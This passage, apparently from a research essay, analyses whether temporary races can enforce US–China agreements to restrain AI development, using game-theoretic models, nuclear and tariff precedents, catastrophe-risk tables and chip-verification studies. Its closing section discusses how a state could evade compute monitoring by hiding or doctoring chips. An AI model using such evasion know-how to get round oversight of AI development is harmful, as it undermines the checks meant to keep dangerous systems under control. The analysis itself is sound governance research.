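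At the end of August 1961, the Soviet government announced that it would resume nuclear testing, and it exploded its first device on 1 September. Two months later it set off the largest nuclear explosion in history. The United States resumed underground tests within two weeks of the first Soviet test, but did not resume testing in the atmosphere until April 1962. Together, the two countries carried out about 175 tests in 1962, more than in any other year. In August 1963, they and Britain signed a treaty that banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water.

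The Cuban missile crisis of October 1962 and public fear of radioactive fallout both helped to bring about the treaty, and it is impossible to say whether the burst of testing made it more likely or only delayed it. The case also differs from a planned temporary punishment. The Soviet Union resumed testing openly, so nobody had to judge whether a warning sign was a real breach, and neither side had promised in advance to answer a breach with a limited series of tests.

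The return to cooperation was also incomplete. The moratorium had covered all tests, but the treaty allowed them underground, where they were hardest to detect from abroad, and both countries continued testing there for decades. In 1996, Downs, Rocke and Peter Barsoom argued in *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News about Cooperation?* that states often keep their agreements because those agreements require little of them. The 1963 treaty partly fits this description, although it did sharply reduce fallout. Its limit was looser than the moratorium's but much easier to monitor, and two AI powers might accept a similar trade after their own agreement breaks down.

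President Kennedy drew a different lesson in a speech in March 1962. The Soviet Union had secretly prepared its tests while the moratorium was still in force. Kennedy said the United States could not match this by keeping its laboratories permanently ready, because first-rate scientists would not go on preparing for experiments that might never take place. A threat to start an AI race has the same weakness. A country that honours the limit may lose the people and habits it would need to carry out the threat, while a country that plans to cheat knows when it will need them.

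### Tariffs and truces, 2025–26

In April 2025, the United States and China repeatedly raised tariffs on each other's goods in retaliation, until the new American tariffs reached 145% and the new Chinese ones 125%. On 12 May, after talks in Geneva, they announced they would cut these rates to 30% and 10% for 90 days.

Within three weeks, each side was accusing the other of breaking the truce. American officials complained that China was still holding back rare earths, metals that manufacturers need for magnets and electronics. China had not banned the exports, but it was slow to license them, and the delay could have meant either defiance or bureaucracy. Of the three cases, this dispute comes closest to an ambiguous alarm. China objected to new American restrictions on AI chips and chip-design software. Negotiators met in London in June and restored the truce.

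The pattern repeated in the autumn. The United States extended its export restrictions to the subsidiaries of blacklisted companies, China announced broad new controls on rare earths, and President Trump threatened an additional 100% tariff from 1 November. On 30 October, Trump and President Xi Jinping met in South Korea and agreed to suspend most of these measures for a year.

The two governments returned to restraint twice in six months, which suggests that retaliation between them need not run out of control. But they put end dates on the truces and none on the punishments, whereas in a burst the race would have an end date and restraint would be the normal state. A truce that expires gives each side a reason to collect new threats before the next negotiation, as both did that autumn.

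Tariffs are also unusually easy to reverse, because a government can remove one in a day. But American law limited Trump's use of them. In February 2026, the Supreme Court ruled that the emergency-powers act he had used for the April tariffs did not authorise tariffs. Trump replaced them with a worldwide tariff under another law, which limits such measures to 150 days unless Congress extends them. That time limit came from American law rather than a bargain with China. It shows that a state can set an end date for its own measures before it adopts them, though a government that wants to continue can look for another law when the time runs out.

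## Can rivals return to restraint after an AI race has moved the frontier?

A cartel that ends a price war sells the same product to the same customers as before, but two AI powers that raced for a year would both end up with stronger systems. They could delete those systems, but their researchers would remember how to build them, so either side could rebuild in secret faster than it had built the first time.

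A burst's lasting effects can make later bursts either a stronger or a weaker deterrent. Suppose that in the running example, each burst did lasting damage that lowered every later payoff by a tenth. A six-month burst would then deter cheating, because a cheat would expect to lose 1.17 instead of 0.66, against a gain of 1. Suppose instead that each burst brought both powers closer to a decisive system and raised the gain from cheating by a tenth. After two bursts the gain would be 1.21, but a one-year burst deters only gains of up to 1.17. The powers would have to make the next burst longer, which would move the frontier further and make cheating more tempting again.

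### A game in which capability never falls

Fudenberg and Koh study what happens when development accumulates. In their model, two firms each choose a speed of development at every moment, from 0 (a complete stop) to 1 (full speed). A firm's capability is the total of its past development. Fudenberg and Koh think their results might also apply to the United States and China.

Meanwhile, a safety threshold rises at a fixed speed g, which is slower than full-speed development. It stands for the level of capability that safety research and institutions can cope with. There is no risk while the frontier is at or below the threshold. Above it, a disaster can strike at any moment and would end both firms' profits for good. The risk depends on how far the frontier is above the threshold and never falls as that distance grows. Firms that stop above the threshold therefore remain in danger until the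 threshold catches up.

Each firm's profit grows with its own capability, at a rate α, and shrinks as its rival's capability grows, at a rate β. In one of Fudenberg and Koh's examples, α = 2, β = 1 and the threshold rises at a rate g = 1/2. If both firms race, their profits grow at a rate of α − β = 1. If both develop only as fast as the threshold rises, which Fudenberg and Koh call pacing, their profits grow at a rate of g(α − β) = 0.5. Joint pacing therefore lowers each firm's profit growth by (1 − g)(α − β) = 0.5.

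A firm that paces while its rival races loses more, because its own progress slows and its rival's does not. In the example, its profits stop growing, and it loses (1 − g)α = 1 by pacing alone.

The firms weigh these costs against the danger of racing. Fudenberg and Koh express that danger as a single number, the effective hazard. It is the constant chance of disaster per unit of time that would make an endless race as bad for the firms as the real one, in which the risk changes over time.

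| Effective hazard | Which plans can last | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Below 0.5 | Racing only | The extra growth outweighs the danger, even when both could slow down together |
| From 0.5 to 1 | Racing or pacing | Both gain by slowing down together, but neither gains by slowing down alone |
| Above 1 | Pacing only | A firm gains by slowing down for a while even if its rival never does |

The running example resembles the middle row, where whether the firms race or pace depends on what they expect of each other. Faster progress on safety makes restraint easier. For example, if the threshold rose at three-quarters of full speed and the hazard stayed the same, the two cutoffs would fall to 0.25 and 0.5.

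### A race that ends when the follower catches up

Fudenberg and Koh compare two complete plans for the firms. Under the racing profile, both develop at full speed whatever happens. Under the pacing profile, two firms that are level at the threshold advance together at speed g. If one firm is behind, it races until it catches up, and the leader slows down or stops to let it, provided that the frontier is not too far above the threshold. Once they are level, both pace.

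Like a burst, this catch-up race is temporary, but its length depends on the size of the lead. Suppose two powers are level at the threshold, safety advances at half of full speed, and one power races in secret for six months while the other keeps pace with safety. The cheat gains a lead worth three months of full-speed work. If it then stops, its rival needs three months of racing to draw level, and both wait another three months for the threshold to reach them. The frontier does not move during this punishment, whereas a burst in which both powers race would push it higher.

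A real catch-up race could last longer than the leader's head start. In *Agreements Have a Clock*, a follower six months behind needs 12 months to catch a leader that has stopped. At first the follower gets 81% of its progress from discoveries that spread from the leader, and it has less left to copy as the gap closes.

The leader will wait for the follower to catch up only if it expects the follower to stop racing afterwards. In Fudenberg and Koh's example, the effective hazard is 0.9 and the leader is at the threshold with a small lead. Racing on is worth 0.345 to the leader, measured against its current rate of profit. Letting the follower catch up is worth less, 0.340, if the follower then keeps racing, but more, 0.370, if both pace from then on.

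It might seem that the threat of an endless race would deter more cheating than the prospect of a short one. But when profits grow exponentially, as they do here, Fudenberg and Koh's grim trigger sustains permanent pacing under the same condition as the catch-up race. If r is the discount rate and λ the effective hazard, the two outcomes that matter are worth

permanent pacing: 1/(r − g(α − β))

endless racing: 1/(r − (α − β) + λ).

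With r = 3 and λ = 0.9, pacing is worth 0.40 and racing 0.345. Pacing is worth at least as much as racing whenever λ is at least (1 − g)(α − β), the lower cutoff in the table.

The endless race deters no more than the catch-up race does. A firm that starts level with its rival can always choose to race for ever, so no punishment can leave it with less than the value of endless racing. The grim trigger is also more limited than the catch-up race, because Fudenberg and Koh prove their result for it only where the risk never exceeds the upper cutoff. At higher risks, a firm may not want to carry out an endless race.

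In the running example, by contrast, a longer race deters cheating more. A cheater gains before anyone can respond, and the alarm may not detect the cheating, whereas firms in Fudenberg and Koh's main model see each other's capabilities immediately.

A catch-up race also makes sense only if the other power is actually ahead. After a false alarm the two powers are level, so a power that raced to catch up would take the lead and advance the frontier. This punishment therefore suits cases in which inspectors can measure how far a cheat has advanced. If they can't, a short race with a fixed end is easier to carry out.

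### The pause after a burst

In Fudenberg and Koh's model, two powers that race together from the safety threshold cannot go straight back to pacing, because the race leaves the frontier above the threshold. They have to stop completely until safety catches up. If safety advances at half of full speed, the stop has to last as long as the race. If it advances at a quarter of full speed, a one-year race requires a three-year stop.

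While they wait, the powers give up growth and remain exposed to disaster. Fudenberg and Koh show that beyond a certain distance above the threshold, two firms that are level do better to keep racing. This distance can be calculated for a simple case in which the risk is the same at any distance above the threshold. The table uses the same numbers as before, with the length of a year chosen so that the powers are as patient as in the running example. The risk of disaster above the threshold is then about 6% a year.

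| Length of burst | Length of the stop | Value of stopping | Value of racing on |
|---|---|---|---|
| One year | One year | 0.366 | 0.345 |
| 21 months | 21 months | 0.345 | 0.345 |
| Two years | Two years | 0.339 | 0.345 |

With these numbers, both powers would want to stop after a one-year burst, but after a two-year burst both would want to continue, whatever end date they had agreed. The 21-month limit is specific to this example, but the existence of a limit adds a condition that is not in the theory of price wars. A burst must be long enough to deter violations and short enough that stopping is still worthwhile when it ends.

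### Does the follower's race add danger?

The catch-up race looks safe in Fudenberg and Koh's model partly because they assume that risk depends only on the frontier, so a follower that races below it adds no danger. This assumption is reasonable if the follower repeats steps that the leader has already taken safely and uses the same precautions.

*Agreements Have a Clock* instead separates the danger of having a powerful system in use from the danger of training a stronger one whose properties nobody yet knows. It assumes that each country runs both risks itself once its own AI can automate machine-learning engineering. A follower that races past this point therefore repeats the dangerous stages of training that the leader has already gone through. In the paper's main scenario, the follower also learns about safety only half as fast as the leader.

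In the paper's simulations, a monthly ceiling on risk lowered the leader's own chance of causing a catastrophe but raised the chance for the world as a whole. The leader slowed down late in its development, and the follower, still racing, caught up with it at a high level of capability. The paper also places most of the danger in those late stages. At full speed, three-quarters of the total hazard falls in the last three months of an 18-month period. The figures are illustrative, but they suggest that a catch-up race would be much safer far below the dangerous stages than near them.

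A lead can also be dangerous if nobody closes it. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) models two states that compete to be the first to use a risky technology. Each state's knowledge grows over time. In every period, a state can wait, use the most powerful version it knows how to build, or use a weaker version that it understands better. More powerful versions are more likely to win the contest, but also more likely to cause a disaster, which is the worst outcome for both states. How bad it is to lose depends on "enmity", which is how much each state dreads the other's victory.

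The state that is behind waits when enmity is moderate or it has little chance of winning, and the danger rises if it catches up. But when enmity is high and it has a fair chance of winning, it takes the risk of using its most advanced technology. In one of the paper's numerical examples, using the most advanced version a state can build carries an 11% risk of disaster, compared with 1% for a version one step below its limit. A state that catches up can therefore get the same performance as before at a much lower risk.

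This supports letting the victim of cheating catch up before restraint resumes, since discovering a breach would probably increase enmity. The danger is greatest while the victim is behind. The leader could shorten that period by handing over methods it had already tested, which would leave the victim less to discover by racing.

### How large a lead leaves the threat intact?

A state fears another race only if its rival could do well in one. Stafford and Trager's *The IAEA Solution* (2022) examines when a state that is behind can use the threat of racing to hold the leader to an agreement. In their model, the leader shares its older discoveries and the other state gives up its own research. If the leader stops sharing or the other state resumes its research, both race from then on.

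When the prize for winning is large and ordinary advances in AI are moderately valuable, rivals can return to restraint only if the gap between them is neither too small nor too large. In one numerical example, a state that is one discovery behind prefers to race because it has a good chance of overtaking the leader. When the gap is two discoveries, both sides keep the agreement. When it is three or more, the leader no longer fears a race and stops sharing.

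Stafford and Trager also considered a leader that pays its rival to stay out of the race. Such payments can sometimes keep the rival out, but the leader keeps advancing while the rival stands still, so the threat behind the agreement weakens. If the rival can foresee that the leader will eventually stop paying, it resumes racing before then. The leader foresees this too, so the agreement may never begin. Sharing technology avoids the problem by keeping the gap between them constant.

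They compare this arrangement to the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, under which states without nuclear weapons agreed not to acquire them and gained access to civilian nuclear technology. The United States and the Soviet Union made this concession when several other countries could have built a bomb within a few years.

In the running example, every burst hurts both powers equally. A real burst might hurt one more than the other, because the side with more chips or better researchers would advance further. If that side ended far ahead, it would have less to fear from the next burst and less reason to keep the agreement. The powers could reduce this problem by agreeing beforehand that whoever leads at the end must share enough of its advances to restore the earlier gap. This promise would be hard to enforce, because the leader would have to honour it when it was strongest.

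### Restraint makes the next race faster

The powers can hold back AI development while they continue to build chips and data centres. If they do, a race that begins after years of restraint starts with far more computing power than one that begins early on. *Plan A's problem with dry tinder*, a July 2026 essay from the research organisation Forethought, compares this build-up to putting up flammable structures near an approaching fire.

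Plan A pauses progress in AI software from about 2030 but lets the world's computing power grow. Forethought estimates that computing power would be about 100 times as large by 2033 and 10,000 times as large by 2040. The AI Futures Project estimates that ten times as much computing power makes a takeoff, the period in which AI rapidly improves itself, about five times as fast. If the agreement collapsed in 2033, a takeoff that would have lasted a year could be over in about two weeks, and in 2040 it might take less than a day.

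*Agreements Have a Clock* uses a more cautious relationship, in which quadrupling computing power doubles the speed of research. If computing power doubles every six months, research capacity then doubles every year. The table applies both relationships to this growth in computing power.

| Years of restraint | Growth in computing power | Time to do a year's work (*Agreements Have a Clock*) | Time to do a year's work (AI Futures Project's estimate) |
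|---|---|---|---|
| One | 4 times | Six months | 4.6 months |
| Two | 16 times | Three months | 1.7 months |
| Five | About 1,000 times | 11 days | Three days |

So after a two-year pause, three months of racing would advance AI about as far as a year of racing would have when the pause began. The follower that needed 12 months to catch a leader that had stopped would need only 5.7 months after the pause.

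This weakens the case for rare alarms and longer bursts, which assumes that a year of racing does the same harm whenever it happens. If computing power keeps growing, a year of racing or secret development becomes more drastic with every year of restraint. If an agreement fixes the length of its bursts at the outset, they might be far too long by the time one is needed.

Knowledge builds up as well. Under Plan A, companies may study new methods but must publish them, and an international body decides which are too dangerous to use. Forethought points out that a cheat could adopt all the forbidden methods almost at once. More companies and countries would also acquire enough computing power for a dangerous race of their own. Plan A acknowledges these problems and relies on the threat to destroy a cheat's data centres.

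Restraint also gives safety research time to advance, which could make a later burst of racing less dangerous. In *Agreements Have a Clock*, one year of ordinary safety research cuts the danger at every later level of capability to about 36% of what it would have been, and two years cut it to about 13%. On those figures, three months of racing after a two-year pause would bring as much progress as a year of racing at the start, with about an eighth of the risk. But these results depend heavily on an assumed rate of learning, set to match a scenario by the AI Futures Project.

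Stafford and colleagues give a reason to expect less benefit from safety research, which is that a state may respond to a safer technology by using a more powerful version. In one example, both states hold back when using their best technology carries a risk of disaster above 20%, but use it immediately when the risk is below 17%. A modest improvement in safety could therefore increase the total danger by leading both states to use that technology.

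Speed itself may not make a race more dangerous. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) notes that a laboratory with more computing power passes through each level of capability faster, so it is exposed to the dangers of that level for less time. The extra speed adds risk if the danger per day rises by a larger factor than the speed does. That seems likely for a takeoff lasting days, since people would have little time to notice a problem and stop. It is less obvious when a year's progress takes six months.

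Forethought leans towards limiting the growth of computing power first and letting software advance slowly. Less potential for rapid progress would then build up for a later race, and the powers could still add chips if this approach proved too risky. The main drawback is that progress through larger computers is probably safer than progress through new software, because developers can keep using systems whose reasoning people can read. New software is also more likely to leak to secret projects.

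Forethought also objects that under Plan A, China would nearly catch up with the United States in computing power and would be more likely to win if the agreement broke down. In Stafford and Trager's model, this change also has an advantage, because China's threat to respond to American cheating would be more believable if it could race effectively. However, China might also be more tempted to cheat.

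### Would the side that is behind stop on time?

A burst with a fixed end requires both powers to stop on the same day, even if one is losing. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) assumes a losing country is tempted to cut corners. Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, tested how people behave in a similar situation.

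They recruited people online and paired them as rival companies developing a technology. In each round, a player chose safe development, which moved them forward one step, or unsafe development, which moved them forward one and a half. Unsafe development also earned more points immediately: 2.4 instead of 1 if the other player chose safe, and 2 instead of 0.6 if the other chose unsafe. The race lasted at least five rounds, and each round after that had a 20% chance of being the last. The player who had moved further won 100 points, or the two split the points if they tied.

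Players who had chosen unsafe development could lose everything even if they won or tied. The chance was 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group, for a player who had chosen unsafe in every round, and proportionally lower for those who had chosen it less often.

Fernández Domingos and Han predicted that players would behave more safely when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%, and that players' general attitudes to risk would affect their choices. The results supported neither prediction. They then looked for other patterns in 2,888 decisions by 338 players. The clearest was that players followed their rivals. In the fullest version of the analysis, the odds of a player switching from safe to unsafe were about 1.8 times as high if the rival had chosen unsafe in the previous round.

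The evidence on falling behind is weaker than the paper's title suggests. When both players had just chosen safe, each step a player was behind raised the odds of an unsafe choice by about a third. This result was barely statistically significant, and it was not significant when the analysis left out the player's first move. Among players who had just chosen unsafe against a safe rival, the estimated effect was small and in the opposite direction. A simpler analysis combining all these situations found no clear effect of position.

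The design may also have encouraged players who were behind to take risks. A player who lost the race faced no setback, so one who expected to lose had little to fear from going faster. But a real AI disaster could harm both powers, whichever was ahead. The players also had no agreement to return to and had not promised to stop by a set date.

The tendency to follow a rival matters more for a burst. If governments behave in the same way, a power that sees its rival still racing after the end date will probably continue too, so even a short delay by one side could prolong the race. Seeing the rival stop would make it more likely to stop as well. It would therefore help if the powers let inspectors confirm to both sides, on the same day, that the other's training runs had ended.

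If a race had a fixed end date, a power that was behind on that date would have a reason to continue, because it might not have had time to catch up. A catch-up race, which ends when the follower draws level, removes this reason, but neither side can know in advance how long it will last. A leader that doubted the follower would stop at that point could decide to keep racing.

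## How dangerous can a burst be before the threat stops being believed?

A race could cause a disaster even if both powers stop it on time. One power might lose control of a powerful AI system, or a frightened government might attack its rival's data centres. The running example has left out this risk so far, so it cannot yet show how much danger the cheated power would accept before refusing to join the race.

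To include the danger, suppose six months of racing end in catastrophe with probability h₂ if both powers race and h₁ if only one does. After a catastrophe, both powers get 0 in every later period. Restraint carries no risk. For now, secret cheating carries none either, so h₁ matters only when one power holds back during a burst.

### Danger can replace length

With a burst of one period, the value of the agreement becomes

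V = 2 + δ[(1 − p)V + pδ(1 − h₂)V].

The only new factor is 1 − h₂, the chance that the powers survive the burst and return to restraint. At δ = 0.9, a 10% risk of catastrophe has the same effect as one more period of waiting, since each multiplies the value of the future by 0.9. A six-month burst with a 10% risk therefore deters as much as a safe one-year burst, and the agreement is worth 17.1 in both cases.

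A safe six-month burst is too mild to deter cheating, but adding some danger makes it a sufficient deterrent. The smallest risk that deters cheating is about 6.5%.

Schelling (1980) explained this use of risk in *The Strategy of Conflict*, first published in 1960. No one will believe a person who threatens to tip over a boat and drown everyone in it, but the same person can rock the boat. Schelling compared a 1% weekly risk of enormous disaster to steady damage worth 1% of the disaster each week. A 6.5% risk over six months is only about 0.26% a week, whereas 1% a week would add up to 23% over the same period.

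In Schelling's analysis, the risk created by such a threat has to be large enough to deter the other side and small enough for the side making the threat to bear. Sometimes no level of risk meets both conditions.

### When would a power refuse to join?

Suppose a burst is due and a power expects its rival to race. If it joins, it gets 0 now and returns to the agreement with probability 1 − h₂. If it holds back, it gets −1 now and returns with probability 1 − h₁. Joining is at least as good if

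δ(1 − h₂)V ≥ −1 + δ(1 − h₁)V,

which simplifies to

δ(h₂ − h₁)V ≤ 1.

The left side is the danger the power adds by joining the burst, multiplied by the value of the future a catastrophe would destroy. The right side is what the power loses by holding back alone.

For example, suppose h₂ is 10%. If one power can race alone without danger, joining the race is worth 13.8 to the second power and holding back is worth 14.4. The second power would hold back, so the threat of a burst is not credible. If racing alone carries a 5% risk, holding back is worth only 13.6, so the second power joins.

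| Share of the danger present when only one power races | Smallest h₂ that deters | Largest h₂ at which a power would join |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6.5% | 6.3% |
| Half | 6.5% | 13.3% |
| Three-quarters | 6.5% | 29.5% |
| All | 6.5% | No limit |

If all the danger comes from the second racer, no six-month burst is both severe enough to deter cheating and credible. Deterrence requires each power to lose at least 2.78 from a burst. Six months' delay accounts for at most 1.75 of this loss, so the danger must account for at least 1.03. But a power that loses only 1 by holding back will not accept a loss of more than 1 from the danger.

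A one-year burst deters cheating even when racing is safe, so it does not have this problem. Powers would join it at risks of up to about 7% per six months if racing alone is harmless, and up to about 15% if racing alone carries half that risk. Lengthening a burst is therefore a more reliable way to make it severe than making it more dangerous.

Under this condition, a better agreement also makes the threat harder to believe. In Abreu's model, players carry out a harsh punishment because cooperation follows it. An AI race could destroy the chance of returning to cooperation, so the more a power values the agreement, the less danger it will accept to enforce it.

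The powers could copy Abreu's rule that anyone who refuses a punishment has to face it again. In the example, a power would then join the race at any level of danger, because if it held back it would lose 1 and only postpone the same risk. But each power would have to be able to tell whether the other had really raced. A government might also have to start a second dangerous race because its rival had been too cautious in the first, and both would gain by agreeing not to.

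All these limits are illustrative and depend on two simplifications. The first is that secret cheating carries no risk of its own. If it is as dangerous as open racing by one power, deterrence becomes easier. Where lone racing carries half the danger, the smallest h₂ that deters falls from 6.5% to about 2.6%. Once the risk from lone racing reaches about 5.6%, a power would not cheat even without punishment.

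The other simplification is to value a catastrophe at 0, the same as racing safely for ever. Most people would consider human extinction much worse than that. If a catastrophe were as bad as the agreement is good, its value would be −17.5. Where lone racing carries half the danger, powers would then join only if h₂ was at most 6.5%, instead of 13.3%, and the smallest risk that deters would fall to 3.3%. If a catastrophe were ten times worse still, the workable range would be about 0.6% to 1.2%, and nobody can measure the danger of an AI race that precisely.

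### How much danger does a second racer add?

Nobody has measured the difference between h₂ and h₁ either, and models of AI competition make very different assumptions about it. *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) models two countries that can each develop AI at a normal or an accelerated pace. If either accelerates, both face the same expected harm from misuse, loss of control or conflict. Once its rival has accelerated, a country cannot reduce this harm by holding back, but it can improve its chance of finishing first by accelerating too. Mutual acceleration therefore remains an equilibrium however large the harm.

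This corresponds to the bottom row of the table, where h₁ equals h₂ and a power always joins. Abraham and colleagues also study a grim trigger, in which both countries accelerate for ever after a breach. Their calculation assumes that a country would rather join than hold back, but that is in doubt when a second racer adds danger.

In Fudenberg and Koh's model, a victim that races while behind the frontier adds no danger, so it has no safety reason to hold back while the cheat is ahead. If the alarm was false and the two powers are level, neither can slow the frontier by holding back while the other races at full speed.

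The second racer adds more danger if each power can lose control of its own systems. Two independent racers are then almost twice as dangerous as one, as in the row of the table where lone racing carries half the danger of joint racing. In the illustrative payoffs of *Agreements Have a Clock*, the risk of catastrophe is 10% if neither country advances, 20% if one does and 40% if both do, so the second racer adds twice as much danger as the first. At that ratio, a power in the running example would join a six-month burst only if h₂ was at most about 9.7%.

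Joining the race could also make an attack less likely. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) argues that a country close to winning a decisive military advantage gives its rivals a reason to attack its data centres first. A rival with a good chance of winning the race has less reason to risk a war. But this would apply only in a race so close that neither side could slow down for safety without falling behind.

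### What false alarms would cost

If each burst carries a 10% risk of catastrophe and one restrained period in ten has a false alarm, the chance of a catastrophe within 20 years is about 30%, even if neither power cheats.

| Punishment after an alarm | Risk per six months of racing | Chance of catastrophe within 20 years |
|---|---|---|
| Six-month burst | 6.5% | 21% |
| Six-month burst | 10% | 30% |
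| Six-month burst | 13.3% | 38% |
| Endless race | 10% | 92% |

If the catastrophe killed everyone, a burst with a 10% risk of causing it would kill about 800 million people on average. Most people live outside the United States and China and would have no say in the agreement. The payoffs in the example include only the two powers' gains and losses, so a burst that looks acceptable to them could still be terrible for everyone else.

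A temporary race is much safer than an endless one, which is the best argument for setting an end date. But the table also shows why a dangerous burst is a poor substitute for a punishment that risks only money or trade.

Schelling called this problem inadvertent fulfilment and compared it to a watchdog that bites passers-by as well as trespassers. The best threat is then only just large enough to deter, because any extra risk falls on people who have done nothing wrong. For a six-month burst in the example, that means a risk of 6.5%.

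If the powers used the stricter alarm, which responds only to strong evidence, a six-month burst would have to carry a 22% risk to deter cheating. The chance of catastrophe within 20 years would still fall to about 8%, because false alarms would be rare. But if lone racing carried half the danger, no power would join a six-month burst with a risk above 11%, so the threat would not be credible. The powers could keep the stricter alarm only by making the burst longer.

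Experience would be a poor guide to how dangerous bursts are. Schelling pointed out that surviving one round of Russian roulette does not show that the game is safe. A burst with a 10% risk of catastrophe would end without one nine times out of ten, so governments that had survived two or three bursts might become less afraid without good reason.

### A threat to race with no way back

*Agreements Have a Clock* suggests that governments would accept much greater danger than in the running example. In its model, a country gets a payoff of 1.0 in a contested race but only 0.6 if it waits while its rival advances, so it prefers to restart its own programme once it detects cheating.

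Suppose each country values survival at 1 and control over the outcome of the race at 4. If the victim restarts, it recovers half of that control, worth 2, and has a 60% chance of surviving, so its expected gain is 1.2. Its development costs rise by 0.6. The risk of catastrophe also rises by 20 percentage points, which reduces the expected value of its survival by 0.2. The gain of 1.2 exceeds the combined loss of 0.8, so the threat to restart is credible.

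If the other numbers stayed the same, the victim would restart as long as the risk of catastrophe in a contested race stayed below about 53%. The victim tolerates this much risk mainly because, in the model, a country that advances cannot stop later, the two countries never return to restraint, and a victim that waits permanently loses all control.

In a burst, by contrast, a victim that waits loses 1 and then gets the agreement back. The paper's result therefore supports the threat to end an agreement more than the threat to interrupt it. The difference would be smaller if the cheat kept a lasting lead after the burst. If the victim lost 2 instead of 1 by holding back, it would join a six-month burst at risks of up to 13.3%, even if a lone racer posed no danger.

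The dangers are greater in the paper's main scenario, where a race that began at the start of the pause would have an 80% chance of ending in catastrophe. At that point the leader would rather wait than respond to cheating, so no amount of monitoring could deter it. Safety research during the pause makes a race less dangerous, and the threat to restart becomes credible after 6.1 months. In a milder scenario, where the race carries a 28% risk, the threat is credible from the first day.

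The paper's assumptions also imply that the danger of a burst would depend heavily on when it happened. In the baseline, one country develops AI at full speed for 18 months, from the automation of machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. The table compares the risk in each six-month part of that period with the limits of 6.5% and 13.3% from the running example.

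| Part of the 18 months | Risk of catastrophe, if none has happened before | Result if this were a burst |
|---|---|---|
| First six months | 4% | Too mild to deter |
| Middle six months | 11% | Severe enough to deter, and credible |
| Last six months | 71% | Too dangerous to join |

A burst of fixed length could thus go from too mild to far too dangerous within a year of full-speed progress. Just before AI surpasses human scientists, about three days of racing would carry a 10% risk. These figures are illustrative and leave out the danger from a second racer. But if most of the danger comes late, as the paper assumes, a threat of a six-month burst that is credible when the powers sign an agreement may no longer be credible after a few bursts have advanced AI.

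### Would a government really join a dangerous race?

Katzke and Futerman argue that a race to superintelligence is too dangerous for any rational government to want, because the usual reason for racing is self-defeating. If superintelligence could overpower every army, losing control of it would threaten the country that built it as much as its enemies. They conclude that states would prefer mutual restraint and would race only if they expected others to. Their argument makes restraint more attractive but leaves the threat of a burst credible, because each state would still join once its rival was racing.

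Their own example shows why. Suppose the United States sees a 10% chance of losing control if it builds superintelligence. If it holds back, it sees a 20% chance that China will build superintelligence, which it considers as bad as losing control. A government that cares only about its own survival will then accept the 10% risk. During a burst, the United States would already know that China was racing, so holding back might look even more dangerous.

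The physicist Arthur Compton took the opposite view during the Second World War, when scientists wondered whether an atomic explosion might set fire to the atmosphere. Compton later said that it was better to accept Nazi rule "than to run the chance of drawing the final curtain on mankind". A government that thought this way would not join a burst, whatever its rival did.

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* calculates how bad a catastrophe must be before a state agrees with Compton. In its model, racing carries a 15% risk of catastrophe and gives a state a better chance of beating a rival that has paused. For two equally capable states in a winner-takes-all contest, its formulas give these results.

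| Cost of a catastrophe, compared with the value of winning safely | What a state does |
|---|---|
| Less than 1.6 times | Races whatever its rival does |
| Between 1.6 and 8.9 times | Pauses if its rival pauses and races if its rival races |
| More than 8.9 times | Pauses whatever its rival does |

The upper limit depends on which state is ahead. It falls to about 3 for a state that would have an 80% chance of winning if both raced, and rises to nearly 15 for its weaker rival. A state that has fallen behind because of cheating may therefore be more willing to join a race than one that still leads. The limit also falls when a head start is a weaker predictor of who will win, to about 2.2 for equal states.

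Other commentators expect states to race however great the danger. The paper cites the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, which argued that a pause by the United States alone would give China an enormous advantage. The institute pointed to the Chinese company Alibaba, whose chief executive had announced a plan for superintelligence backed by more than $53 billion. The plan shows that at least one Chinese company wanted to continue, but it doesn't show what the Chinese government would do if it believed a race had a one in ten chance of killing everyone.

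No government has yet had to make this choice, so no direct evidence can settle the dispute. Each view may also be right at a different time. A government might readily join a race while AI is still well below the dangerous stages, when the risk looks small and the ground it would lose by staying out looks large, but refuse the same race a year or two later.

In the running example, the threat can stop being credible while it is still needed. This happens if racing alone is fairly safe but racing together is not, because each power's best outcome is then to race while the other holds back. A cheat could continue openly, knowing that its victim would not dare to join. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* finds a similar outcome, in which the leader pauses for safety and the weaker state races to overtake it. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, by contrast, mutual racing stops being an equilibrium at high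 risks, but the firms then pace without any threat. The threat is also unnecessary in the running example if racing alone is dangerous enough to deter a cheat.

The threat could also stop being believed if the powers disagree about the danger. Suppose one government thinks a burst carries a 2% risk and the other thinks it carries 20%. The first might cheat because it believes the second would not respond. Each government would therefore have a reason to hide its fears from the other, even though shared fear is probably what brought them to an agreement. A leader who has told voters that an AI race could kill them will also find it hard to threaten convincingly to start one.

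## How reliable and how fast must detection be?

A power that joined a dangerous race after a false alarm would take the risk with no cheating to punish. The running example assumes that an alarm follows cheating half the time (q = 0.5) and compliance a tenth of the time (p = 0.1), but nobody appears to have estimated either number for a real AI agreement. Researchers have measured only how well particular instruments work, mostly in small experiments and simulations.

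### What would set off the alarm?

An agreement would probably start with declarations. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes that the United States and China ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP (arithmetic operations) and monitor those above 10²². Training the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took about four times as many operations as the ban would allow.

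A power could break such rules by misusing chips it had declared or by hiding chips from the inspectors, and it would choose the method least likely to get it caught. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) points out that a system of checks is therefore only about as good as its weakest part. In the running example, q has to describe the kind of cheating that is hardest to detect.

Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, report that the research organisation Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. They expect that further work could trace many of the rest but would leave around a million unaccounted for. New chips are easier to follow because so few factories can make them. Inspectors could also test a sample of chips for tampering. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications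 of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, calculate that testing one chip in 1,000 would give a 63% chance of catching a batch of 1,000 doctored chips, but only about a 10% chance of catching a batch of 100.

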